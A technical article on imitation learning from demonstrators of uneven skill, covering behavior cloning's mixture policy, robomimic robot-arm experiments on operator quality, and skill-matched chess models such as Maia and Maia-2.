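# Imitation learning from demonstrators of uneven skill and quality

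## Behavior cloning and the ways demonstrators differ

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of people or other systems doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most people can pick up a nut and drop it over a rod, but very few could write a formula that scores every possible movement of a robot arm toward the rod. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists autonomous driving, helicopter flight, robot control and game-playing programs among the applications, and uses the same framework to analyze language models that generate text piece by piece.

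A demonstrator is a person or system whose recorded actions serve as training data. Experts are scarce and expensive, so large collections usually come from many demonstrators, whose skill varies widely. A public chess server, for example, stores games by both beginners and the world champion. A system that learns from all of them could play like the champion, like the beginners or like something in between. The result depends on the training objective and on how the good demonstrators differ from the bad ones.

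### The training objective

A *state* is the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the demonstrator does in it. A *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *reward* is a number that scores a step. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode. A *demonstration* records one episode as a sequence of states and actions.

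In chess, the state is the position on the board and the action is the move. The player receives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A demonstration is one player's side of one recorded game.

For a robot arm, the usual way to collect demonstrations is teleoperation, where a person steers the arm remotely. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people of uneven experience steer simulated arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser, some of them from thousands of miles away. The resulting collection, called robomimic, appears repeatedly in research on uneven demonstrators. In one of its tasks, Square, the arm has to place a square nut on a rod. The state includes the positions of the gripper and the nut, the action is the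 next motion command, and the reward is 1 once the nut sits on the rod and 0 until then.

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict what the demonstrators did. Given $N$ recorded pairs of state and action, training searches for the policy that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_k \mid s_k),$$

the average log-probability of the demonstrated action. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the same expression with a minus sign in front, as a loss to minimize.

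Suppose 100 players reached the same chess position. Sixty of them captured a knight with the queen and lost the queen two moves later; the other forty captured it safely with a pawn. A policy that gives the queen capture probability 0.6 and the pawn capture 0.4 has an average log-probability of about −0.67 on these moves, the highest possible. A policy that plays the pawn capture 99 percent of the time plays much better chess, but its average is about −2.77. Training to maximize this average would therefore move the second policy toward the first, making it lose the queen more often.

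Robot commands are continuous, so the formula often takes another form. Mandlekar and colleagues write the basic objective as the squared distance between the policy's command and the demonstrator's. The two forms are equivalent if the demonstrated commands scatter around the policy's command in a bell curve of fixed width, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a negative squared distance plus a constant.

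Neither version contains a term for the reward, the outcome of the episode, or whether an action was good. Foster and colleagues define demonstrations as reward-free, and although they call the demonstrator an expert, they allow the expert's policy to be arbitrary and not necessarily optimal. Suppose that training chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. They show that after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie) between the episodes that the copy produces and those that the demonstrator produces is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so with more data the copy approaches the demonstrator's behavior, including its mistakes.

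Mandlekar and colleagues tested how behavior cloning handles a mix of good and bad demonstrations. For each of 100 starting positions, one experienced operator recorded a demonstration in which the arm placed a can in the correct bin and another in which it picked the can up and tossed it out of reach. Trained on all 200 demonstrations, plain behavior cloning succeeded in 64 percent of attempts, and a version with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 70 percent. The version with memory gets a nearly perfect score when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone. Adding reward labels did not reliably solve the problem, as the three algorithms in the study that use them scored 6, 45 and 75 percent on the same data.

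A cloned policy also makes mistakes that no demonstrator made. A small error early in an episode can lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it predicts poorly and makes more errors. Unlike these copying failures, the errors that uneven demonstrators introduce persist even when the policy copies the demonstrations accurately.

The missing term matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because imitating people is one proposed way to ground an AI's behavior in human judgment. The main alternative is to optimize for human approval. In Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, the agent takes the action it estimates a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. This target includes a judgment of whether the action is good, and it can favor actions the overseer would never have thought of, but it is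 only as sound as the overseer's ratings. A companion essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, describes approval as best suited to weak reasoners that are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation as best suited to systems powerful enough to copy human behavior. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, adds that a supervisor cannot evaluate a plan whose terms he does not understand. Much of imitation's appeal is that it does not involve searching for whatever the rater will like, but it carries over the mistakes of the people imitated.

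### Four kinds of difference

"Low-quality data" is a loose phrase. Two demonstrators can differ in at least four ways, and behavior cloning treats them differently.

**Individual errors** are mistakes that differ between demonstrators. One operator closes the gripper too early, another overshoots, and a third knocks the nut sideways. Mandlekar and colleagues mention missed grasps and noisy movement as typical signs of an unpracticed operator, and *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes novices as slower, more error-prone and less steady than experts.

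*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) turns this picture into a formal model. It assumes that every demonstrator, however weak, starts from the optimal action $a$ for the state $s$. An unskilled demonstrator may then execute a different action $u$, drawn from a distribution $p(u \mid s, a, k)$ that depends on the demonstrator $k$. The model therefore treats amateurs as knowing what to do but failing to carry it out. This is a reasonable description of someone with an unsteady hand on a controller, but it fits a chess beginner poorly, because beginners often don't know the right move.

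**Shared errors** are mistakes that many or all demonstrators make in the same situation. The sixty players who lost the queen all took the knight because it looked free. Chess records make such errors easy to find, because hundreds of people reach the same popular positions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected those positions and trained a neural network to predict in which of them a significant fraction of players would make a large mistake. The network outperformed competitive baselines, which it could not have done if blunders fell at random across positions. At least part of human error in chess therefore comes from the position and not the player.

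A policy trained only to predict actions has no information beyond what people did. When demonstrators make different errors, the right action may still be the most common one in the records. But when they share an error, the most common action is wrong, and the action counts alone do not show this.

**Differences of style** arise when demonstrators act differently without making mistakes, as when one strong chess player opens with the king's pawn and another with the queen's pawn. Tangkaratt and colleagues call demonstrations "diverse" when they come from experts who behave differently but equally well, and "diverse-quality" when they come from people who differ in both behavior and skill.

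Differences in style can still harm the learned policy, depending on the training objective. Suppose that half the operators steer the arm 10 centimeters to the left of an obstacle and half steer 10 centimeters to the right. The single command that minimizes the squared error is their average, which steers the arm straight into the obstacle. A policy that can give separate probabilities to "left" and "right" avoids this problem by picking each side half the time. Because of this risk, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, recommend collecting data from one highly skilled expert. One of their test sets mixes data from two simulated experts with similar performance but different habits, and their method tries to pick out the records of just one.

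**Limits of speed or equipment** are the fourth kind. A slow demonstrator may do everything correctly and still take twice as long. In robomimic's Square task, the two operators labeled "better" averaged about 9 seconds per demonstration, and the two labeled "worse" averaged about 18.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, asked how much of the gap between these two groups is due to slowness. They trained policies on each group's demonstrations separately, let every attempt run for up to 200 seconds, and recorded when it first succeeded. On Square, under robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, a training set from the worse operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the better operators to reach the same success rate. Under a limit of 100 seconds, the factor fell to 1.11. With 100 demonstrations each, the policies trained on the worse operators'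 data went from 35 to 52 percent success with the extra time, while the others rose only from 55 to 57 percent. Much of the gap on Square therefore came from slowness that the policies had learned from the worse operators. In robomimic's Can task, which involves moving a can between bins, the factor fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the gap there must have another source.

Sometimes a demonstration is poor because of the equipment rather than the operator. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes a simulated reaching test in which adding a 200-millisecond delay to the control link doubled the time operators needed to reach a small target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. Operators overshoot, wait for the image to catch up, and then correct. The demonstration still counts as a success, and the recording includes the detour.

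The Maniformer team then tested how policies handle such detours by training four versions of one robot model on 100 demonstrations each of moving blocks, in which 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the records contained pauses and detours. Between the cleanest and the most contaminated set, the average path of the robot's wrist grew by 21.5 centimeters in the demonstrations and by 19.4 centimeters in the policies' own movements, so the policies reproduced about 90 percent of the wasted distance. They reproduced only about 45 percent of the increase in jerkiness. These percentages come from one model on one task and may not generalize, but they show that cloning can reduce one flaw of a demonstration and keep another.

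Demonstrators can also base good actions on information that the robot's sensors don't capture. In another of the team's experiments, a block lay outside the robot's camera view, but the operator could see it directly and always reached with the nearer arm. The policy trained on these demonstrations chose the correct arm in 50 percent of trials, no better than chance. When the operators instead began each demonstration by making the robot lean over to bring the block into view, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials.

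Real demonstrators show several of these differences at once, and a label such as "worse" covers them all.

### Ratings

In chess and Go there is a finer measure of skill than "better" and "worse". A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from game results. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player with rating $R_A$ against an opponent with rating $R_B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

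where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games, which could mean 66 wins, 20 draws and 14 losses. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91. Only the difference matters, so the numbers have meaning only within one pool of players.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the constant is 20, a player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points, while the favorite would have gained about 5 by winning. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the games for McIlroy-Young and colleagues, uses a successor to Elo called Glicko-2, which also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. When they wrote, the mean rating there was 1525, with 5 percent of players below 1000 and 10 percent above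 2000.

Ratings let researchers sort demonstrators by skill without judging their moves, and chess models that imitate players of one chosen level depend on this. But a rating summarizes only results, so two players rated 1500 may lose through quite different mistakes. Ratings also depend on speed, because a player who runs out of time loses, and Lichess keeps separate ratings for game formats with different time limits.

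## What a cloned policy learns from a mixture of demonstrators

Behavior cloning fits a single policy to the data from all the demonstrators. That policy gives only one set of action probabilities for each state, so it cannot match each demonstrator separately. With enough data, it learns the *mixture policy*, which is the average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted in each state by how much of the data there each demonstrator supplies.

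### The mixture formula

Let $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ be the policy of demonstrator $i$, and let $w_i(s)$ be the fraction of the recorded actions in state $s$ that came from that demonstrator. The mixture policy is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s).$$

To see why training leads to it, consider all the records of one state. With plenty of data, action $a$ makes up a fraction $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ of them. The average log-probability that a candidate policy $\pi$ gives to these records is

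$$\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log \bar\pi(a \mid s) - D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The last term, $D$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The candidate with the highest average log-probability is therefore the mixture policy itself.

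In a chess position with one best move and one tempting blunder, weak players might supply 70 percent of the recorded moves and strong players 30 percent.

| Move | Weak players | Strong players | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| Tempting blunder | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| Other moves | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The clone plays the best move with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. That is more often than the weak players (0.2) but half as often as the strong ones (0.7). Its most likely move is the blunder, which strong players rarely make.

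The weights depend on the state, because demonstrators do not all reach the same states equally often. If $c_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of all recorded steps, and $d_i(s)$ is the fraction of those steps that the demonstrator spends in state $s$, then

$$w_i(s) = \frac{c_i\, d_i(s)}{\sum_j c_j\, d_j(s)}.$$

Weak players get into bad positions more often, so they supply more of the data there. In the example, 92 percent of the players who blundered are weak (0.35 out of 0.38), compared with 40 percent of those who found the best move. Suppose that in a later position, each group again chooses the best move and a blunder at the same rates as before. In games that continue from the best move, the clone now plays the best move 50 percent of the time and blunders 26 percent of the time. In games that continue from the blunder, it plays the best move 24 percent of the time and blunders 47 percent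 of the time. One mistake makes the next more likely because the clone is then copying mostly weak players.

For some models, the state includes everything that happened earlier in the episode. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to predict the next move from the written record of the game so far. Every earlier move carries some information about how good the player is, so the weights on different demonstrators can shift as the game goes on, and can differ between two games that reach the same position.

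The formula describes an ideal case with many records of every state. Zhang and colleagues point out that in long chess games, the data are very unlikely to cover the possible positions after about move 15. The network then has to generalize from similar positions, so the mixture policy only approximates what the network learns.

Slow demonstrators also get more weight because recording software saves a robot's state and command at a fixed rate, so a demonstration that takes twice as long contains twice as many training samples. In robomimic's Square task, the "worse" operators take about twice as long as the "better" ones. Guo and colleagues calculated that in a set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each group, the worse operators supply 66 percent of the training sequences under robomimic's default settings.

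Tangkaratt and colleagues derived a version of the formula in which each demonstrator's weight is fixed at the probability of collecting a demonstration from that person. They concluded that standard imitation methods tend to reach only average performance on such data. They also warned that learning is often unstable because experts and amateurs tend to visit very different states. Methods that select or reweight demonstrations, covered in a later section, try to change the weights before or during training.

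### Why the mixture earns an average reward

Suppose the best move in the example leads to an expected score of 0.6, the blunder to 0.1 and the other moves to 0.4. The weak players then average 0.29 and the strong players 0.51. The clone averages 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.356. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards, so averaging the probabilities also averages the expected rewards.

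Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove a general limit, their Proposition 1. They assume that $k$ demonstrators each supply an equal share of the data in every state. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy over some fixed set of test states. Then

$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i).$$

A policy that samples from the mixture cannot beat the best demonstrator, and it matches the best one only if all the demonstrators are equally good. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a larger data set or network would not remove this limit. Weighting the demonstrators unequally would not remove it either, as long as the weights are the same in every state. The limit applies to a policy that samples actions with the probabilities it learned. A later section explains when a policy can exceed the limit by sampling at low temperature, which concentrates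 on the most likely action.

The result of one simulation is consistent with the proposition. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places. They created simulated experts who each knew the same fraction of these facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. They then trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs generated by these experts. When the model sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

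Zhang and colleagues noted that the limit might fail if the weights vary between states, and left the analysis to future work. For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's, so each would score 60 percent on a test split evenly between the two fields. If the lawyer gave 80 percent of the recorded answers about law, and the cryptographer gave 80 percent of those about cryptography, a clone of the pooled records would beat both people without any change in temperature, scoring 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 percent, in each field.

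Abreu and colleagues derived a condition that two demonstrators $a$ and $b$ must meet for this to happen. Write $r_a(s)$ and $r_b(s)$ for their expected rewards in state $s$. The clone's advantage over $a$ in that state is $w_b(s)\,(r_b(s) - r_a(s))$, because it differs from $a$ only when it copies $b$. Its advantage over $b$ is $w_a(s)\,(r_a(s) - r_b(s))$. To beat both, the clone needs a positive average for each of these expressions over the test states. Adding them gives

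$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(w_a(s) - w_b(s))\big] > 0.$$

In words, each demonstrator must tend to supply more of the data in states where he is the better of the two. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the clone's reward in any single state is an average and cannot exceed the reward of the best demonstrator there. If the strong chess players are better in every position, no set of weights can make the clone outperform them.

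Abreu and colleagues tested the idea by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 clusters and giving each simulated expert a specialty. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts overall. With enough experts, the trained model answered almost every question correctly, and its accuracy rose as the experts wrote more about what they knew and less about what they did not. By default, the researchers took the model's single most likely answer, so these scores may reflect low-temperature sampling as well as the model's weights.

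If all the demonstrators start from the same chess positions and face the same opponents, a perfect clone does no better over complete games than they do on average, even though the weights vary a great deal from one position to the next. Suppose that demonstrator $i$ supplies a fraction $q_i$ of the episodes and has an expected return of $J_i$. On the first step, the clone is in the same states as the demonstrators, and it chooses each action as often as it appears in their pooled records. It therefore reaches each possible second state as often as they did, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The clone's expected return is $\sum_i q_i J_i$, which is again the average. This result doesn't apply to the lawyer and the cryptographer because they faced different questions from the start, whereas the chess players reach different positions only through their own moves.

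### When training averages the actions themselves

The mixture policy only takes actions that some demonstrator might have taken. Fitting a single continuous command by squared error, as in the earlier obstacle example, can instead produce an action that none of them would take, because the best command by that measure is the mean,

$$u(s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\mu_i(s),$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s average command in state $s$.

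If half the operators steer 10 centimeters to the left of an obstacle's center and half steer 10 centimeters to the right, a policy that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half the records and 400 on the other half, for an average of 200. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle has an error of 100 on every record, so training favors the collision. If 70 percent of the operators go left, the command with the lowest average error is 4 centimeters to the left, which still hits any obstacle that extends more than 4 centimeters to that side.

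A policy that averages actions can do worse than every one of its demonstrators. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because the reward for the average of two actions need not lie between their rewards. Even a single expert who sometimes goes left and sometimes right can cause this failure. Robotics researchers call such data *multimodal* because the recorded actions form several separate clusters, or modes. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes the result as "mode-averaging artifacts" that lead to suboptimal or unsafe behavior.

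The remedy is to let the policy represent several clusters at once. A mixture-density policy outputs a weighted sum of bell curves,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{m} \alpha_m(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\ \mu_m(s),\ \sigma_m^2(s)\big),$$

and the network computes the weight $\alpha_m$, center $\mu_m$ and width $\sigma_m$ of each curve from the state. Training maximizes the log-probability of the recorded actions. One curve can settle on the left-hand route and another on the right-hand one, leaving almost no probability in between. The curves stand for clusters of actions and need not correspond to individual demonstrators.

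Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much the bell curves in their best cloning method help by replacing them with a single predicted command. Success rates fell considerably for policies trained on data from several operators. The largest drop was on Transport, a task in which one robot arm passes a hammer to another. With the exact positions of the objects as input, the success rate on Transport fell by 58 percent of its original value.

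Diffusion policies are a more flexible solution. During training, the software adds random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, leaving a command or a short sequence of commands. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which applied this method to robot control, describes the network as learning a gradient field, a set of directions that lead from any candidate action toward more probable ones. Near each route around the obstacle, the field points toward that route, so different random starting points end on different sides. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that robot policies increasingly use diffusion or a related technique, flow matching, to handle the variety in human demonstrations.

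These methods prevent the policy from averaging different actions into a bad one, but they do not help it distinguish good actions from bad ones. If a diffusion policy fits the data perfectly, it reproduces the mixture policy, including its mistakes. In the chess example, moves are discrete and cannot be averaged, yet the clone still blunders 38 percent of the time.

### The first robomimic comparison

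Mandlekar and colleagues designed part of robomimic to measure the effect of uneven operators. They recruited two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two inexperienced ones, and labeled the pairs "better", "okay" and "worse". Each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task, so each pair supplied 100. The researchers trained policies on each pair's data and on combinations of pairs. For comparison, they also trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator. On Square, the policies succeeded at these rates:

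| Training data | Plain behavior cloning | With a memory of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worse (100) | 22% | 39% |
| Okay (100) | 27% | 45% |
| Better (100) | 59% | 66% |
| Worse and better (200) | 47% | 73% |
| Okay and better (200) | 57% | 74% |
| One experienced operator (200) | 79% | 84% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the success rate of plain behavior cloning from 59 to 47 percent, but raised the success rate of the version with memory from 66 to 73 percent. On the simpler Can task, plain cloning also fell, from 83 to 76 percent, while the version with memory was already near 100 percent.

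Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people do not act on the current observation alone. Another possible reason follows from the mixture formula: a policy that receives the last few steps as input can give more weight to operators whose movements match the arm's recent motion, and so switch between operators' habits less often.

Every combined set was also twice as large, so the comparison cannot show whether combining the groups in itself hurt performance. A gain from more data could have hidden any harm from mixing. The time limit also puts policies that have learned to move slowly at a disadvantage.

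### What a weaker operator's demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues tried to separate these effects by reusing the recordings from the better and worse pairs on Square and Can, varying both the number of demonstrations and the share from the worse pair. On Square, they trained 768 policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with worse shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They repeated most of these combinations with 24 random seeds, which determined the choice and order of demonstrations and the randomness in training. On Can, they trained 216 policies. All the policies used robomimic's cloning method with memory and a mixture of five bell curves, and they tested every policy for a given task from the same 100 starting positions.

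Their main measure is the *data multiple*, the factor by which one training set must be larger than another to give the same success rate. To estimate it, they converted each success rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They then fitted a straight line for each type of training set,

$$\text{log-odds} = c + \beta \ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The slope $\beta$ is the same for all types, but the constant $c$ differs. If the line for the better operators has constant $c_0$ and another line has constant $c_p$, the data multiple is

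$$k = \exp\!\left(\frac{c_0 - c_p}{\beta}\right).$$

On Square, the multiple of 1.55 within 25 seconds means that a policy trained on about 62 demonstrations from the worse operators performs as well as one trained on 40 from the better ones. The shared slope is a simplification, because sets with worse demonstrations had somewhat flatter lines on average. This suggests that the multiple grows with the size of the set.

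Most of the gap on Square disappears with a 100-second limit, because the policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations inherited those operators' slowness. Among attempts that succeeded with a single grasp, these policies took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as the better operators' policies. In the demonstrations, the ratio was 1.74. The worse operators' policies also inherited a tendency to regrasp and pause. With 100 demonstrations, they picked the nut up again after a first grasp in 27 percent of attempts and were nearly motionless 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent and 8 percent for the better operators' policies.

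On the Can task, a longer time limit closes much less of the gap. Late successes made up 14 percent of the successes within 100 seconds for policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations, and 2 percent for the other policies.

Guo and colleagues also trained diffusion policies, which can represent many kinds of action, on Square at two data set sizes. These did better overall but still copied the pace of slow demonstrators. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the better operators succeeded within 25 seconds in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 62 percent for those trained on the worse operators. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 76 and 75 percent.

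To measure the cost of mixing, the researchers first calculated what a mixed set should be worth if each demonstration kept the value it has in a set from its own group. If a fraction $p$ comes from the worse operators, the predicted multiple $k_{\text{add}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k_{\text{worse}}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $k_{\text{worse}} = 1.55$, this gives 1.22, so a half-and-half set would need about 49 demonstrations to match 40 from the better operators. It actually needed about 55, which is 13 percent more than predicted, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 21 percent. The excess was between 13 and 14 percent at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late successes cannot account for it. On Can, the excess was 9 percent, with an interval of 1 to 17 percent.

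Slow demonstrations supply two thirds of the training sequences, but changing their weight did not remove the excess. The researchers trained another 576 policies on Square, half with the default sampling and half with every demonstration drawn equally often, whatever its length. The excess was 15 percent with default sampling and 14 percent with equal sampling.

With 100 demonstrations, the largest size, and a 100-second limit, the half-and-half policies did worse than those trained on either group's data alone. They succeeded in 47 percent of attempts, compared with 52 percent for policies trained only on the worse operators and 57 percent for those trained only on the better ones. The 5-point difference between the half-and-half policies and the worse operators' policies has an interval of 1 to 9 points. With 24 demonstrations, these two kinds of policy succeeded almost equally often,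 and under the 25-second limit, the half-and-half policies were slightly ahead.

The mixture formula does not predict this result, because a perfect copy of the mixture would succeed at a rate between those of the two groups. The loss must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the difficulty of learning several ways of moving when examples are limited. Guo and colleagues offer one explanation consistent with their data, which is that operators move at different speeds, so nearly identical observations come with different commands.

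Combining operators reduced success even when both were good, so low skill alone does not explain the harm. With 40 demonstrations in total, policies trained on a single better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both better operators together. The effect also varied between pairs. With 100 demonstrations, two of the four pairs of one better and one worse operator needed about 30 percent more data than predicted under the 25-second limit, while another pair needed about 15 percent less. The 13 percent figure may not carry over to other teams, since it comes from only four operators and two simulated tasks, but the differences between pairs suggest that the compatibility of demonstrators' habits matters as well as their skill.

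The worse operators' demonstrations can still help. On Square, Guo and colleagues added them to an existing set from the better operators, and success rose at all four sizes of addition they tested. Under the 25-second limit, adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped as much as adding about 18 better ones. But the worse demonstrations take almost twice as long to record. The researchers estimate that a team building a new data set saves money by hiring the worse operators only if they earn less than a third of the better operators' hourly pay. For a team adding to a set it already has, the threshold is about a quarter.

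## Chess and Go models matched to human skill levels

A clone trained on pooled records averages over everyone who reached a position. If each record also carries the player's rating, training can average over players of one strength instead. For a rating $r$, the mixture policy becomes

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s, r) = \sum_i w_i(s, r)\,\pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $w_i(s, r)$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of the records of state $s$ at that rating. In the chess example from the previous section, the pooled clone found the best move 35 percent of the time. A clone that knew which group to imitate would find it 20 percent of the time as a weak player and 70 percent of the time as a strong one.

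Engineers can match models to human skill levels by training a separate network for each level. They can also give a single network the player's rating as an input, a method known as *skill conditioning*. Researchers have used both methods on board games, mostly to make practice opponents and teaching tools, so they want to keep the demonstrators' mistakes.

### Maia

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a set of nine neural networks that each imitate Lichess players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network was trained on 12 million games in which both players were in its band.

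Maia's design comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both programs, a network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead through the likely replies before the program chooses. The researchers kept the type of network but trained it by behavior cloning on the games of human players of similar strength, to predict the move that the person played. They also removed the search, so Maia plays the move that its network predicts is most likely.

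Leaving out the search raised prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including each player's previous six moves in the network's input added another 3 points.

The researchers measured *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the person played. They tested every network on 10,000 new games from each band, or about 500,000 positions per band. They skipped the first five moves by each player, which many people know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. For five of the networks, they reported where accuracy was highest:

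| Network's training band | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network's accuracy falls smoothly on both sides of its peak. It is lowest, at 46 percent, when the 1900 network predicts the moves of players rated 1100. Most of the networks are most accurate for players rated slightly above those they were trained on, perhaps because stronger players make more good moves, and good moves are easier to predict.

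An accuracy near 50 percent may be better than it sounds, because even a perfect copy of the players would not reach 100 percent. People choose different moves in the same position, and a single guess can match only some of them. In the earlier example, a perfect copy of the pooled players would match 38 percent of their moves.

The nine networks also closely resemble each other. The 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65 percent of positions, although by the Elo formula a player rated 800 points higher should score about 99 points from 100 games. People at both levels play many of the same moves, and the difference in their results comes from the remaining positions.

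### Why a weakened engine does not make human mistakes

Before Maia, developers usually made computer opponents of human strength by weakening a strong program. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

They first limited how many moves ahead Stockfish, a leading chess program, could search. The 15 limited versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. Every version they plotted, including those that played weakly, predicted strong players better than weak ones. The version with the shallowest search, at depth 1, matched more human moves than the one at depth 5. For players of almost any level, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions.

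They also tested eight versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training, from nearly random play to world-class strength. These matched at most 46 percent of the human players' moves, and each version's accuracy barely changed with the players' ratings. One version matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

A weakened chess program can lose as often as a person but make different mistakes. A search limited to a few moves misses whatever lies beyond that limit, but it examines everything closer in, so it rarely leaves its queen where a pawn can take it. A person may calculate one line six moves deep and still make that blunder. A half-trained Leela makes the errors of a network that started from random moves and hasn't finished learning, and these don't resemble any person's errors. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that Stockfish gains and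 loses strength "largely orthogonally" to the way people do.

### Predicting mistakes

Maia's networks and all versions of Leela predict bad moves less accurately than good ones. But almost every Maia network predicts moves more accurately than every Leela version at each level of move quality, including the worst mistakes. Training on human games therefore captures some of the errors as well as the good moves.

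Move-matching accuracy understates how well a model predicts errors, because the model gets credit only if the error is its first choice. In the earlier example, 10 percent of strong players make the tempting blunder. A perfect model of those players would give the blunder a probability of 10 percent and never rank it first.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They calculated the chance of winning before and after the move by taking Stockfish's evaluation of each position and looking up how often Lichess players had won from positions with that evaluation.

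The training set contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 percent when it also received Stockfish's evaluation and details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. A random forest, a simpler statistical method, scored 56.4 percent from the board and 63.0 percent with the extra information. Most of the network's ability to predict blunders therefore comes from the position, as one would expect if players share many errors.

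The network mentioned earlier as evidence of shared errors covers positions that appeared more than 10 times in the data. It predicts whether more than 10 percent of the players who reached a position blundered, and the best version was right 76.9 percent of the time, again on a balanced test. This evidence has two weaknesses. A position with only 11 visits passes the threshold after two blunders, so chance affects some of the labels. Almost all the repeated positions also come from the opening or the end of the game, so the evidence barely covers the middle, where positions rarely recur.

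### Maia-2

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent from one skill level to the next. In the same position, one network may predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again. Real players usually improve more steadily. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

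Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers to represent each one. The first part of the network extracts features from the board without using the ratings. Two later blocks combine these features by *attention*, a calculation of how much each feature should draw on the others, and the ratings affect how they are combined.

Tang and colleagues trained the model on 169 million games with 9.1 billion positions. They included extra copies of games between players of very different strength so the model could learn how people play against much stronger or weaker opponents.

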